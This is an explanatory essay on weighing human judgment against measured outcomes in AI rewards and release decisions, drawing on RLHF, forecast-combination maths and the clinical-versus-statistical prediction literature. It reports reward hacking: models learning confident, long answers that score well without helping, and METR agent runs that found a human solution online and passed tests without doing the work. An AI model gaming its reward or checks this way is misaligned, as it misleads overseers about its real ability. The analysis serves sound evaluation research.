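# When holistic human judgment should override measured outcomes in AI objectives

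## What it means for judgment to override a measured outcome

AI developers use both measured outcomes and holistic judgment to train their systems and decide which versions to release. Measured outcomes are results recorded by a fixed procedure, such as a test passed, an answer matched or a purchase. Holistic judgment is a person's overall verdict on a case, reached without a fixed formula for combining the evidence. The two often agree. When they conflict, someone has to decide how much weight to give each, and judgment overrides the measure if that person follows the judgment instead. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s by comparing expert verdicts with statistical rules.

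*Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an AI agent's attempt to add a small function to a public code library. The function cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji into its parts. The agent's code does the same job as a human programmer's version and passes all 26 of that programmer's tests. METR's reviewers still judged the change unfit to add to the library as it stood. They found too few new tests, documentation below the project's standard, formatting faults and long-winded code, and estimated that fixing these problems would take about 15 minutes.

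A newer example shows more clearly that a reviewer can know things a test does not record. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) presents a coding benchmark with grading criteria written by the maintainers of open-source projects, who decide what goes into the code. One task asks for a new function, LOG_WARNING, through which every warning in a program must pass. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the program's error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the code now assumes that LOG_WARNING and the error output will always lead to the same place, which a later change to the function could make false. Under the grading criteria, this is a reason to reject the model's code, even though no test of the program's current behaviour would catch it.

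### How each signal enters training

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its parameters determine the probability of each possible next token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning adjusts those parameters. The developer samples several answers to each of many prompts, scores each answer with a number called the reward, changes the parameters to make the tokens of high-reward answers more likely, and repeats. The reward usually covers the answer as a whole, so everything the developer cares about has to fit into that one number.

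Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics. There is no single correct text to compare the answer with, so the developer turns to evaluators, people who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of such choices to score new answers in the evaluators' place. The standard version assumes that each answer has an underlying score r and that the chance of an evaluator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

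P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Disagreement among evaluators is therefore consistent with the model, which treats it as random variation around the underlying scores. Lambert adds that the preferred answer need not be correct. The evaluator has said only which answer is better, and both may be wrong.

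A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check instead. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 if it is not. For code, the program runs a set of tests and typically returns 1 only if all of them pass, though some developers give partial credit. The check costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer the same reward every time. But it covers only what its developers wrote into it, so a solution with muddled reasoning still gets full marks if the final number is right.

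### Three places where an override can happen

A maintainer who rejects a change that passes its tests overrides the measure in a single case. This is the most familiar form of override and the easiest to contain, because the maintainer can see the details of the case and a mistaken rejection affects only one change, which its author can repair and resubmit.

Overriding works differently inside a training reward, because the developer sets the terms in advance and no person looks at most of the answers. Lambert notes that a developer can add a reward model's score to a verifiable reward in a linear combination. Suppose the reward is V + kP, where V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is a preference score between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, no wrong answer can beat a correct one, and P only ranks correct answers against each other and wrong answers against each other. With k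 = 2, a wrong answer with P = 0.9 earns 1.8, while a correct answer with P = 0.2 earns 1.4. A developer who chooses k = 2 has let judgment override the correctness check throughout training, perhaps without noticing.

A release decision covers a whole model and affects every user. The developer has to weigh benchmark scores and usage figures against the impressions of people who have tried the model. Averages over many outputs can all be biased in the same direction, even when they look reliable. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, so a release decision that relied on the pass rate alone would have overrated those agents.

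### Noise and bias

Judgment can go wrong in two ways, and they call for different remedies. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, whether by different people or by one person on different days. Bias is error in a consistent direction. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the equation that links them:

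mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If code reviewers' ratings have noise with a standard deviation of 2 points and a shared bias of 1 point in favour of long comments, a single reviewer's mean squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging the ratings of four reviewers who judge independently halves the noise and reduces the error to 1 + 1 = 2. With a hundred reviewers the error is 1.04, and adding more cannot bring it below 1 because they all share the bias.

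Expert judgment can be seriously noisy, even when experts assess work on their own projects. When METR showed maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68% of them. The setting was somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the projects' usual automatic checks were missing, so some of the remaining 32% may not be noise. On average, the maintainers rated these changes about 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that much of the disagreement was over borderline cases.

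Evaluators of AI answers show both kinds of error. Lambert mentions that preferences drift as a person labels many examples in a row, and that evaluators consistently favor longer answers, certain formatting, a good opening and agreement with their own beliefs. Adding evaluators would help with the drift if each drifted differently, but it would not help with a shared preference for flattery.

Measures have biases too, and can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that tests taken from a past code change can be too strict, because their author wrote them to confirm one particular solution. A different and equally good solution then fails, however many times the test is repeated.

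### Collecting evidence and combining it

A person making a holistic judgment both notices the relevant facts and weighs them against each other. Someone can be good at one and poor at the other. A project can rely on the person to notice the facts and use a mechanical rule to weigh them, meaning any explicit procedure that always produces the same result from the same data.

In METR's review of the emoji function, reviewers marked each change for five possible faults: broken core functionality, thin testing, poor documentation, formatting errors and other problems of code quality. A fixed rule then counted a change as acceptable only if it had none of them. METR describes the changes as judged holistically, but nobody formed an overall impression at the last step. Lu and colleagues formalize more of the process. Their maintainers decide in advance which criteria are blockers and how much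 weight the others carry. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change receives a weighted sum. A language model even assesses soft qualities such as readability, by comparing the code with a written description.

In the conflict over LOG_WARNING, the reviewer knew something that the tests didn't check. Once the maintainer has written it down as a criterion, the rule can apply it to every later attempt without any override. This takes more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time per task in this benchmark, and it works only for objections that somebody has thought of beforehand.

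### The best weights for two signals of one goal

Suppose a measure M and a judgment J both estimate the same quantity, such as the quality of a code change in points. Each equals the true value plus an error that averages zero. In 1969, Bates and Granger showed how far to trust each of two such estimates when both are forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the work that followed, treats their paper as the starting point of the field.

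Give the judgment a weight w and the measure the rest, so that the combined estimate is (1 − w)M + wJ. Write s_m and s_j for the standard deviations of the two errors (their typical size) and r for the correlation between them. The combined error then has the variance

(1 − w)² s_m² + w² s_j² + 2w(1 − w) r s_m s_j

Setting the slope of this expression with respect to w to zero gives the best weight for the judgment:

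w = (s_m² − r s_m s_j) / (s_m² + s_j² − 2 r s_m s_j)

If the measure has a typical error of 1 point, the judgment has a typical error of 2 points, and the errors are uncorrelated, then w = 1/5, so the measure gets a weight of 0.8 and the judgment 0.2. The combined variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, which gives a typical error of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 points. This is about a tenth lower than the error of the measure alone, even though the judgment is twice as inaccurate as the measure.

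Correlation erodes that gain, as the same formula shows for other values of r:

| Correlation r | Weight on judgment | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.89 |

At r = 0.5 the judgment adds nothing, because two signals with these error sizes have exactly this correlation when the judge copies the measure and adds some random scatter. A reviewer who looks at the test results first and lets them decide the verdict does nearly the same. A judgment should get weight for the information it adds about the goal beyond what the measure already provides, and its accuracy alone is a poor guide to that. In *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011), the benefit of combining two unbiased forecasts likewise depends on the correlation of their errors as well as on their size. The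 negative weight in the last row is correct, because the judge exaggerates an error that the measure shares and subtracting some of the judgment cancels it, but using this in practice requires knowing r very exactly.

A full override is the extreme case of weighting, in which the judgment gets all the weight (w = 1). With independent errors, it is right only if the judge never errs or the measure carries no information. But a judgment with a modest weight can decide a particular case. Suppose a project accepts any change whose estimated quality is above zero. The measure puts a change at +0.5 and the reviewer puts it at −3. The weighted estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, so the project should reject the change, even though the measure counts four times as much as the reviewer. If the reviewer had said −1, the estimate would have been +0.2 and the project should accept it. A good policy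 can therefore let strong objections decide close cases while most decisions still follow the measure.

### What the formula assumes

The weights are best only if the forecasts are unbiased, the weights sum to one, and the loss from an error grows with its square, whether the forecast is too high or too low. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) sets out these conditions for any number of forecasts. The last condition is doubtful wherever accepting bad work does more harm than refusing good work, and *Forecast combinations* reports that the best weights can depend strongly on such an asymmetry. For AI objectives, three assumptions matter most.

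Data on the errors in test results and human judgment can determine how to weight them only if both estimate the same goal. Tests of the emoji function estimate whether it behaves correctly, whereas a maintainer also considers whether the project can support the code for years. If those are separate goals, the developer must first decide how much each is worth.

The weights in the example assume that neither signal is biased. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) summarises Bates and Granger's procedure as first checking for bias and correcting it, then favouring the forecast with the smaller errors. An undetected bias can change the weights a lot. If the measure in the example reads 2 points too high, its mean squared error is 1 + 4 = 5, against 4 for the judgment, and the best weight on the judgment rises from 0.20 to 5/9, or about 0.56.

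Finally, this requires that nobody is optimizing against either signal, but reinforcement learning does. Selecting high-scoring answers is enough to introduce bias. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then, on average, only 1.5 points better than average, and the other 1.5 points are error. So a measure that is unbiased over all answers overestimates the ones that training rewards. Training also changes which answers the model produces, so the error can keep growing. Lambert describes the typical course, in which the reward keeps rising while the answers' real quality peaks and then falls. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting away from the starting model, which slows this process.

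A model can score well without doing good work, whether the score comes from judgment or from automatic checks. It can learn to write long, confident answers that a reward model scores highly but that help nobody. In several of METR's runs, which used automatic checks, the agent came across the human programmer's finished solution online. METR had to exclude those runs because a copied solution can pass every test without showing that the agent could do the work.

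## Parole, psychiatry and admissions: experts compared with formulas

The longest record of comparisons between human judgment and mechanical rules comes from settings with little or no optimization pressure. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess wanted to know whether the facts in a prisoner's file predicted who would violate parole, and how such predictions compared with the opinions of prison psychiatrists. He scored men whom Illinois had already released on parole, so they could not have changed their behaviour to raise their scores.

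*Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces parole scores to an exchange in 1923. A professor at the University of Oregon had argued that none of the 60-odd pieces of information available to a Massachusetts parole board would improve its decisions. Hornell Hart, a researcher in Iowa, replied that the same data could halve the rate of violations. He proposed that the board give each man a "prognostic score" and look up how earlier men with similar scores had behaved.

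### A score from 21 factors

Burgess used the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons, to compare their outcomes on 21 factors such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. According to Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), a man received one point for every factor on which he belonged to a group with a lower violation rate than parolees as a whole, and Burgess added up the points without weighting them. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936), Burgess remarked that the statistics nearly always agreed with common sense: married men, men with regular work before their arrest and men with no criminal record were good risks.

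In the table for the prison at Joliet, one of the 68 men with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 men with four or fewer. Overall, 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole. Two psychiatrists had also sorted prisoners into likely violators, unlikely violators and doubtful cases.

| Predictor | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
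| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Score, success predicted from 10 points | 86% | 51% |
| Score, success predicted from 7 points | 76% | 69% |

The score has two rows because later accounts disagree about its results. Recht's *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) gives 86% and 51%, while Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a passage with 76% and 69%. The Joliet table yields both pairs, depending on the number of points required to predict success. With a cutoff of ten points, the score did at least as well as either psychiatrist in both columns. With a cutoff of seven, it was somewhat worse at predicting success and much better at predicting violations.

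The psychiatrists had the advantage of being able to set hard cases aside as doubtful, and Burgess did not report how many they set aside. The score also had an advantage, because Burgess awarded points according to how these same men had behaved. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, consider this second advantage negligible because the sample was so large, the list of factors was fixed beforehand and the factors were weighted equally. That is plausible for men of the same period, but the tables soon became less accurate. Schuessler describes a check on 1,108 Illinois men paroled in 1939 and 1940, whose violation rates were on average about 13 percent lower than a 1938 table predicted. The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin later found that the ratio of first-year parole violations to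 the five-year total was stable, so the table could be corrected every year.

The psychiatrists were also fairly easy to beat. Predicting success for all 1,000 men at Joliet would have been right 71.5% of the time. The score is right 72.2% of the time with a cutoff of ten points and 75.7% with a cutoff of seven. Schuessler reports that 22 published parole tables reduced errors by an average of only 16% compared with making the same prediction for everybody.

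### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, turned such comparisons into a general question in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether an actuarial rule or a clinician predicts more accurately, given a fixed set of data and a few possible outcomes. An actuarial rule predicts mechanically from how often each outcome has occurred in the past. Clinical judgment, meaning the conclusion a specialist reaches informally, is holistic judgment.

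Meehl's claim is narrower than his book's reputation suggests. As Recht points out, Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and he recognized that someone might have to observe a patient's behaviour or facial expressions before there was any data to combine. Meehl distinguished the kind of data from the method of combining it. A psychiatrist can interpret test scores by intuition, and a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression as an input. He also measured accuracy over many cases, so a brilliant prediction about one patient counted as only one success.

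Researchers often gave the experts more data than they gave the formula. Theodore Sarbin studied 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term grades by putting two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Counsellors had both numbers plus interest and personality tests, an eight-page form, an earlier interviewer's notes and their own interview with the student. For men, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with actual grades, against 0.35 for the counsellors. For women, the figures were 0.70 and 0.69. Meehl wrote in 1954 that the two methods did not differ significantly, but Grove and Meehl later called the men's difference significant. With only 73 men, a gap of that size could easily be chance, but the extra information still gave the counsellors no visible benefit.

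Other admissions studies had similar results. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the freshman dean's office predicted the grades of 100 students from school rank, examination scores, letters of recommendation and personal statements. A formula that used only rank and scores did about as well as they did, and slightly beat two of the three. In a study by Melton, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than an equation that used only two numbers, and three were more accurate, but not significantly.

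Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the selection criteria were. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. He cautioned that nearly all the studies dealt with predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, that only five evaluated clinicians individually, and that some formulas had not been tested on a new sample.

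### Three meta-analyses

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. According to Grove and Meehl, it excluded studies in which the expert and the formula made predictions about different people, or in which only the expert could skip difficult cases. The expert had more information than the formula in most of the included studies, and never had less.

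The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons, so Grove and Meehl took the median difference within each study as its result. They counted a method as better if its lead was at least as large as the gap between hit rates of 50% and 60%. By that standard, the formula was better in 64 studies, the two were roughly even in 64, and the expert was better in eight. Those eight studies had no profession, subject or kind of prediction in common. Years of experience made little or no difference to the experts' accuracy relative to the formula.

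Grove and colleagues report that, depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%. Even the lowest share for formulas is about twice the highest share for experts. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate.

Grove and Meehl count a tie in favour of the formula because the formula costs less. Meehl estimated that a case conference in a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as a clerk applying a formula under supervision. But a tie can also be a reason to combine the two, if the expert's judgment adds information that the formula lacks. A tally of wins and ties doesn't measure whether it does.

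Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues looked only at mental-health practitioners in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies spanning 56 years. In the 48 comparisons that met their strictest standards, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. According to Recht, 52% of these comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% showed similar accuracy and 10% favoured the clinician.

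Nathan Kuncel and colleagues did the same for hiring and university admissions in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013). Predictions of job performance correlated at 0.44 with later performance when a formula combined the evidence, and at 0.28 when people combined it in their heads. The formula therefore accounted for about 19% of the variation in performance, and the people for about 8%. Some of these people were experts who knew the jobs and organisations well, so unfamiliarity does not explain the gap well.

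### Why an average favours a rule

Recht argues that this result is close to a mathematical necessity once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. Let y be 1 if a man violates parole and 0 if he does not, and let p be the prediction. A penalty S(p, y), chosen in advance, measures how bad each prediction turned out to be. Now group together all the people with the same recorded data x. If n_x of the N people have data x, and a fraction q_x of them violate parole, the average penalty is

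Σ (n_x / N) × [q_x S(p_x, 1) + (1 − q_x) S(p_x, 0)]

where the sum runs over all the groups, and p_x is the single prediction for everybody in a group. To make the total as small as possible, one makes each bracket as small as possible. Apart from the prediction itself, a bracket contains only the group's violation rate and the chosen penalty. The best prediction therefore depends on nothing else.

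With the Brier score, a common penalty equal to (p − y)², the bracket becomes q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope is 2(p − q), which is zero when p = q, so the best forecast is the group's rate. Of the 85 men at Joliet with five or six points, 67.1% violated parole. Forecasting 67.1% for each of them gives an average penalty of 0.22, while forecasting 90% gives 0.27. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in an expert's forecasts would add 0.04 to the average penalty.

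The derivation shows that some rule does at least as well as any expert who has the same data, but it doesn't show how to find that rule. The rates q_x come from the outcomes one is trying to predict, so a working formula has to estimate them from earlier cases, and the Illinois tables show how quickly such estimates can go out of date. Burgess's equal weights were not optimal either. Meehl's evidence matters because it shows that even crude formulas, fitted to past cases or weighted by guesswork, were usually good enough to match the experts.

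The argument also requires that everyone with the same recorded data get the same prediction. An expert who knows something outside the record can separate better from worse risks within such a group, and so predict more accurately than the best rule based on the record alone. Sarbin's counsellors had access to such information and gained nothing from it, but a gain is mathematically possible.

### Who chooses the score

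Recht calls this dependence "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score determines which decisions are best. If a parole board using Burgess's table considers releasing a future violator exactly as bad as holding a man who would have succeeded, it should refuse parole to every group with a violation rate above 50%, which means the 110 men with fewer than seven points. If it considers the mistaken release one and a half times as bad, the threshold falls to 40%, and it should refuse 287 more men on the same data, for a total of 397 men with fewer than ten points.

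The definition of failure matters just as much. The Joliet table separates minor from major violations. If the board counts only major violations and again treats mistaken refusals and mistaken releases as equally bad, it should refuse parole only to the 25 men with the lowest scores, because theirs is the only group in which more than half committed a major violation.

Comparing hit rates cannot settle such choices, and in parole the choices were far from neutral. Stevenson and Cox argue that eugenic ideas about inborn criminality helped define the task of the early scores, which was to separate occasional offenders who deserved parole from habitual ones who needed permanent confinement. Burgess's factors included the nationality of a prisoner's father.

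All these studies compare how well experts and formulas predict a recorded outcome, and the choice of outcome is never in dispute. Suppose a psychiatrist recommends parole for a man because prison is ruining his health, even though he will probably break a minor rule. If he breaks it, the recommendation counts as an error, even if releasing him was right. Recht makes a similar point about doctors and trial judges, who often consider benefits that the score leaves out. The research is therefore strong evidence against letting experts override a formula merely because they expect to predict the same outcome better, but it provides little evidence about cases where experts object to the outcome being measured.

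### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known example of a justified exception. A formula gives a professor a high probability of going to the cinema on Friday night, 84% in Grove and Meehl's version. Then someone learns the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. No sensible person would keep to the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. Rare facts of many kinds can together affect a sizable number of cases, so the rarity of each one is not a good reason to ignore them all.

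Meehl accepted all this but insisted on checking how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different. Grove and Meehl make the argument with yes-or-no predictions. When the clinician and the formula agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. Exactly one of them is right in each of those cases, so a clinician who was right in more than half of them would be more accurate overall. The studies generally found no such advantage, and Grove and Meehl infer that clinicians' broken-leg exceptions tend to be mistaken. They suggest that people believe otherwise because they remember the errors they prevented and forget the ones they introduced.

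Grove and Meehl go on to admit that this inference is too quick. Many disagreements arise because the clinician weighs ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, not because of special circumstances. Suppose a clinician disagrees with the formula in 100 cases. In 20 of them the clinician has spotted something like a broken leg and is right 16 times. In the other 80 the clinician is right only 30 times. The clinician is therefore right in 46 disagreements and the formula in 54, so the formula does better in a study of these cases. Yet following the formula except in those 20 cases would produce 12 more correct predictions than always following it.

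Grove and Meehl recommend a high threshold for such exceptions. The broken leg is convincing because anyone can check that the professor is in a cast, and everyone knows how a cast affects a person's plans. A parole board that makes an exception for a prisoner's "changed attitude" is usually unsure whether the attitude has changed and whether the change will affect his behaviour. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether clinicians could pick out the good exceptions. Later research on people who can overrule a formula has begun to fill that gap.

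### Objections from clinicians

Some practitioners replied that there was no need to choose between the methods because they used both. Grove and Meehl answer that a dental school cannot both admit and reject an applicant, so when the committee and the equation disagree, the school has to follow one or the other. The school does have to make a single decision, but it can base that decision on a weighted combination of the two forecasts.

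The psychologist Robert Holt raised a more serious objection in *Clinical and Statistical Prediction: A Reformulation and Some New Data* (1958). He thought many of the comparisons were unfair because the statisticians had studied what went with good grades before they wrote their equation, while the clinicians often had to predict an outcome they had never examined. He wanted clinicians to study the outcome first, choose their data accordingly and practise on earlier cases. In research on doctors applying for psychiatric training, judges who had prepared this way did better than judges who had not.

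The meta-analyses partly address Holt's point. In these studies, the typical expert had more information than the formula, and experience and professional training made little difference to the result. But a clinician can work for 20 years without checking how any prediction turned out, so years of experience are a poor measure of the preparation Holt had in mind.

In *When Clinical Description Becomes Statistical Prediction* (2004), Drew Westen and Joel Weinberger objected to the word "clinical" because they thought the debate had confused the person who observes a patient with the method of combining the observations. Clinicians can describe patients reliably if they use a standard set of statements and record how well each one fits, and a formula can then make good predictions from those descriptions. This largely agrees with Meehl, since Grove and Meehl also allow a formula to include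 a skilled clinician's rating or a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn. Westen and Weinberger add a reason to value the observer, whom people tend to dismiss when they repeat that formulas beat clinicians.

### Observing and combining

In *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* (1966), Jack Sawyer sorted 45 studies by how the researchers had collected their data and, separately, by how they had combined it. Combining the data with a formula worked better than combining it by human judgment, whether the data came from tests, human observers or both. The most accurate approach was to collect both kinds of data and combine them with a formula. Sawyer concluded that clinicians could contribute most by supplying ratings for a formula rather than making the prediction themselves.

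Two older studies show that experts can supply useful observations yet combine them much less accurately than a formula does. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman built a scale to predict how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions, some highly speculative, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Wittman set the weights by judgment, drawing on earlier studies. The scale put about 81% of the patients in the correct one of five outcome groups, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The staff's score is probably too high, because their earlier forecasts may have influenced the meeting that assessed the results.

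Pollock quotes Meehl's account of another study, in which skilled readers of case files rated specific factors from a client's first interview. A crude index of those ratings correlated 0.52 with the client's later progress in a fresh sample of 47 cases. Three of the same readers also predicted progress directly from the same interviews, but their predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another. The readers had noticed the relevant facts but lost information when they tried to combine them in their heads.

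Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the data included a clinical interview. A vivid conversation may lead interviewers to form an overall impression early and interpret later answers in light of it.

In 1955, Daniel Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's interviews of recruits, as he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers had been talking to recruits for 15 to 20 minutes and then forming a general impression of how well each would do, but these impressions were almost useless as predictions. Kahneman, who had just read Meehl's book, chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each, for example about the recruit's past jobs and punctuality. Interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before going on to the next. They were not to think about the recruit's future in the army, because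 a formula would predict that from the scores.

The interviewers complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to finish the six scores, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give one overall rating. When commanders' evaluations arrived some months later, the sum of the six scores predicted them much better than the old interviews had, though still far from perfectly. To his surprise, the closed-eyes rating did just as well as the sum. He gave the two equal weight in the final score.

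The holistic rating was worthless in one interview and useful in the other, mainly because of what the interviewer had done beforehand. Having to give six scores forced the interviewer to gather evidence on every trait and commit to a score for each before a general impression could influence them. This suggests that anyone who wants a holistic verdict should ask for it last. It doesn't show that the interviewer's final impression added information to the six scores, since an impression that only summarized them could have predicted equally well.

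### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman later worked with Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied fire commanders and admired their ability to assess a burning building. They had expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can notice reliably relate to what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

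A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds are stable and the player sees the result within minutes. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes recognize a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it, because they have seen many infants and soon learned which ones were ill. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein doubt that anyone can reliably intuit the long-term price of a single share, because the available cues predict it so poorly. An expert's confidence doesn't show which situation they are in, since people can feel equally sure in both.

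Skill in one part of a job may not extend to the rest of it. A therapist sees at once how a patient takes a remark, but may never find out whether the patient relapsed two years later. For the prison psychiatrists in Illinois, parole violations were hard to predict and feedback was slow. Even the best parole tables of the period only weakly distinguished violators from other men. Parole lasted five years, so a psychiatrist who followed every case would still have waited years to learn which opinions had been right.

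## From formulas fitted to clinicians to reward models fitted to raters

Fitting a formula to past outcomes requires a record of them, which often doesn't exist. A psychologist who answers calls at a suicide prevention centre only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used this example to ask whether anything could improve the psychologist's forecasts without outcome data. A clinician's judgments vary with tiredness, boredom and distraction, and a formula that imitated how the clinician usually weighs the evidence would leave out this noise.

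### A formula fitted to each clinician

Goldberg tested the idea on data Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients, whom seven hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used each patient's scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, to rate how likely the patient was to be psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scales that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses.

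Goldberg then compared the ratings and the formulas with the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the person it imitated. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical formula's predictions at 0.31. When he fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons. The gain is small, but it required no new evidence, since the formulas were fitted only to the psychologists' own ratings.

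### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. A judge cannot see the criterion itself, such as a patient's illness, and has to infer it from cues, the pieces of information that are visible. In 1964 researchers turned this picture into an equation that breaks a judge's accuracy into parts:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

The terms come from two linear formulas that use the same cues. One predicts the outcomes and the other predicts the judgments.

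- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- R_e is the predictability of the outcomes, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for them.
- R_s is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the best linear formula for them.
- G is the match between the two formulas, the correlation between their predictions. It is high if the judge weighs the cues roughly as the outcomes warrant.
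- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the judgments that the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to be right when departing from the formula.

The equation follows from splitting both the outcomes and the judgments into a part predicted from the cues and a remainder. If outcomes and judgments each have a standard deviation of 1, their predicted parts have standard deviations of R_e and R_s, and their remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²). The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, so neither remainder correlates with the other variable's predicted part. The correlation between judgments and outcomes is therefore the sum of G R_e R_s, which comes from the predicted parts, and the second term, which comes from the remainders.

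Replacing the judge with the judge's own formula makes R_s equal to 1, so the second term disappears and accuracy becomes G R_e. Take a judge with G = 0.9, R_e = 0.8 and R_s = 0.7. If C = 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50, while the formula's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The judge beats the formula only if the second term exceeds the difference of 0.216. The square roots in that term are 0.6 and about 0.714, which multiply to about 0.428, so C has to exceed 0.216 / 0.428, or about 0.50.

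C also measures how much information the judge adds. When the judgment is combined with the best formula for predicting the outcomes, it explains a share C² of the variation that the formula leaves unexplained. With R_e = 0.8 and C = 0.5, the formula explains 64% of the variation and the judgment explains a quarter of the remaining 36%, so the combination has a correlation of √0.73 ≈ 0.85 with the outcomes. This judge is no more accurate than a formula imitating the judge, but discarding the judgment would lose a good deal of information.

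Goldberg's psychologists had little of this kind to contribute. On average, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. They would have needed a C of about 0.13 to match the formulas fitted to them. Adding a typical psychologist's ratings to the best formula for the diagnoses would have raised its correlation by less than 0.01. The 181 patients from one setting were an exception. For them, C was 0.19, G was only 0.24, and the psychologists were more accurate than their formulas (average correlations of 0.20 and 0.13).

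### Equal weights

A formula fitted to a clinician's judgments could do well because it captures the clinician's expertise or merely because it is consistent. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes tried to separate these explanations by comparing judges and their formulas with formulas whose weights were random. In the random formulas, only the direction of each cue was fixed, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour, and all cues were put on a common scale. The table gives correlations with the actual outcomes.

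| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
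| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

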